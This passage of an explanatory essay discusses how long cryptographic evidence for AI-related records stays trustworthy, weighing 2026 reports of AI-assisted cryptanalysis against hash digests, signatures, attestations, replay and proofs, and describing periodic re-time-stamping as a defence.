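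In September, Weis (2026) published the two factors of an 896-bit RSA number in *RSA-896*. Factoring such a number reveals the secret key, just as anyone who sees that 33 is 3 × 11 in the earlier RSA example can work out the secret number 7. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Real RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) considers keys of that size still out of reach for ordinary computers. *New RSA number factored* equates a slightly smaller key, of 862 bits, with 74 bits of security, or about 2⁷⁴ attempts. Finding a SHA-256 collision would take about 18 quadrillion times as many attempts.

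Neither result involved a hash function. Public-key schemes like HAWK and RSA rely on a tidy mathematical structure that gives the key's owner a shortcut, and an attacker can look for another shortcut in the same structure. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) argues that symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, should resist AI better because their designers deliberately made them messy. SHA-256 scrambles its input in a similar way, so the argument probably applies to it too.

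The direct evidence on hash functions is also fairly reassuring. Anthropic found improvements of less than a factor of ten to existing attacks on SHA-1 and on Poseidon, a newer hash function that some proof systems use because proving its computations takes relatively little computing power. A tenfold improvement against SHA-256 would cut the time to find a collision from 11 billion years to about one billion.

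An advance as large as the one against HAWK, which Anthropic describes as halving the effective key size, would be more serious. If someone halved the exponents for SHA-256, a collision would take 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is feasible, but a second preimage would still take 2¹²⁸. Old digests would therefore still be reliable, but readers could no longer trust an operator who published a new record under SHA-256. An operator can prepare now by also publishing a root computed with SHA-512, whose digests are twice as long.

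Forecasts over several decades deserve little confidence, though. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that includes attacks on hash functions, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the first tier. They also found a flaw in one encryption scheme and an error in the published security proof of another, both apparently unknown before. Anthropic says its models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

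### Signatures are the weaker part

Signatures may fail long before digests do. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies cited discoveries by AI companies but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the schemes.

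Valsorda infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Many signature schemes are based on elliptic curves, including the popular P-256 and Ed25519. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes both by implication, but not RSA. Garrett finds further support in *What do we do with keys?* (2026), citing Chrome's plan to stop trusting P-256, but not 2,048-bit RSA, for certificates that sign other certificates. The inference is reasonable, but nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed it. Soghoian notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST's own statement names no algorithms.

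If Valsorda is right, many records are already at risk. Certificate Transparency logs commonly sign tree heads with P-256, witnesses commonly use Ed25519, and Intel's attestations use P-256. Someone able to break these schemes could work out the secret keys from the public ones. They could then sign a false tree head, date it March 2026 and add the signatures of all 15 witnesses. The quorum calculation would no longer help, because the forger wouldn't need to corrupt any witnesses. A reader with a printed copy of the true root could still tell which tree head was real.

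Newer signature schemes may not last either. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, uses mathematical objects called lattices. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. The group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems that can switch schemes quickly. A log could sign each tree head with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a standard whose security depends only on hash functions.

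### How the four approaches age

| Evidence | What a reader needs in 2070 | What would let a forger fake it | Can anyone make it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed or widely copied digest | The record and the hash function | A second preimage | No |
| Attestation | The manufacturer's certificates and firmware records, and the program's code | A broken signature scheme or a stolen chip key | No |
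| Replay | The weights, the inputs and a working engine | Access to the model, if nothing fixes the date and seed | Yes |
| Proof of inference | The proof, the weight commitment and a checking program | A collision, or a broken curve in some systems | Yes, if the weights survive |

A public log can still serve as evidence decades later if many people hold copies of its digests, as with the digests that Surety published in newspaper notices. A reader in 2070 could check a record against one of those copies with a few lines of SHA-256 code. The log's signatures matter less once thousands of people have copied its root digest.

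Attestations are the hardest evidence to verify decades later. A chip's key and signature scheme are usually fixed at manufacture. Garrett says that most TPMs (security chips that hold a device's keys) more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, so their owners can't simply switch to ML-DSA. A reader in 2070 would also need to know which firmware flaws the manufacturer had acknowledged by 2026, and the manufacturer may have deleted that list or gone out of business. The operator should archive the certificates, the lists of withdrawn keys and the security notices with each attestation.

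Replay doesn't depend on a manufacturer's secret, and the computing should get cheaper. A model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes, which libraries could easily store. Preserving the software and chips that run the model is harder. Alves and colleagues never got matching outputs from two generations of Nvidia GPU, and in 2070 there may be no working H100 to test on. Future engineers could emulate an H100 in software, but only if they knew the exact order and rounding of every addition. A model that uses integer arithmetic avoids this problem, so an operator who expects people to reopen the question should consider running one from the start, even without proofs.

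Rerunning the model to reproduce a record also can't show when the record was made. If the weights are public, a forger in 2070 could run the old model until it reached the opposite conclusion from the original record, and the forged record would replay perfectly. Readers would need the log to tell which record came first.

Proofs have the same limitation, and they also need the hash function to provide stronger protection. A forger who invents a proof creates all of its internal commitments, so a collision may be enough, and SHA-1 has already lost its resistance to collisions. Faster computers also reduce the safety margin. At Solberg's odds for Sable of 1 in 10³¹ per hash, a forger trying 10²¹ hashes a second would need about 300 years on average to pass off a false proof. At a thousand times that speed, it would take about four months. Proof systems that use elliptic curves could fail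 sooner, since some rely on pairing-based cryptography, an elliptic-curve method that is also on the NSA's list.

The drand beacon also uses pairings, so someone who broke them could calculate its future values and choose a prompt or a set of documents to suit the seeds. Breaking them in 2070 wouldn't affect seeds drawn in 2026, but new declarations should combine drand's value with one from an unrelated source, such as a public lottery.

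### Renewing the evidence

Evidence can outlast the cryptography behind it if someone time-stamps it again before that cryptography fails. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta suggested this in 1992, and the IETF published a standard format for it, RFC 4998, in 2007. Under that standard, if only a signature scheme is weakening, the archive puts a new time-stamp on the old one. If the hash function is weakening, the archive also has to hash the whole record again.

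Suppose the operator publishes the record in 2026 with a SHA-256 root, and in 2045 cryptographers announce an attack that makes SHA-256 look shaky. The archive then renews the evidence:

1. It collects the record, the 2026 tree head, the witnesses' signatures and everything a reader needs to check them.
2. It confirms that all of this still passes the old checks.
3. It hashes the complete text of every entry, together with the old evidence, using a newer function, and builds a new tree.
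4. It has witnesses sign the new root with a current signature scheme, and publishes the root widely.

If a reader in 2070 hashes the record and its old evidence with the newer function and gets the 2045 root, neither has changed since 2045. In 2045 nobody could find a second preimage for SHA-256, so the 2026 root still identified only one record. The reader can conclude that the record has not changed since 2026.

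Only a new digest of the text itself can distinguish the original entries from forged ones. Time-stamping just the old root would be quicker, but it would not be enough. In the toy tree, the first two digests, 14 and 27, combine to give 31. So do 21 and 24, because 3 × 21 + 7 × 24 is also 231. A forger who found entries with the digests 21 and 24 could substitute them for the originals without changing the root from 43, so a new time-stamp on it would fit both versions.

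Rehashing the text is quick, but the archive should also renew any proofs. At a gigabyte a second, the 110 terabytes of FlashProve proofs for a six-billion-token record would take about 31 hours to rehash. Outsiders can't renew redacted fields because they don't have the text. The auditor who holds it must supply new salted digests.

Operators who published records with elliptic-curve signatures need the first kind of renewal now. SHA-256 is still sound, so they can leave the entries alone and get a new time-stamp on the old tree heads and signatures, which total a few kilobytes.

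### The cost of a missed renewal

Suppose instead that the archive does nothing in 2045, someone publishes a practical second-preimage attack in 2060, and the archive renews the evidence in 2063. The new time-stamp shows that the record existed in 2063, but for three years anyone could have made a different record with the 2026 root. The archive may have renewed a forgery, and no later time-stamp can show whether it did. Readers would have to find complete copies from before 2060, perhaps in libraries that had no contact with one another, and compare the text.

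The archive's staff may not know when the danger begins, either. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and a hostile government that found a similar weakness would probably not announce it. Renewing every ten years is therefore safer than waiting for a warning. The operator can also publish digests from two differently designed hash functions, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, so a forger has to match both.

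On a ten-year schedule, the evidence would need four renewals between 2026 and 2070. Anyone with a complete copy of the record and its evidence can do them, including the people who opposed the transfer, so the operator doesn't have to survive that long.
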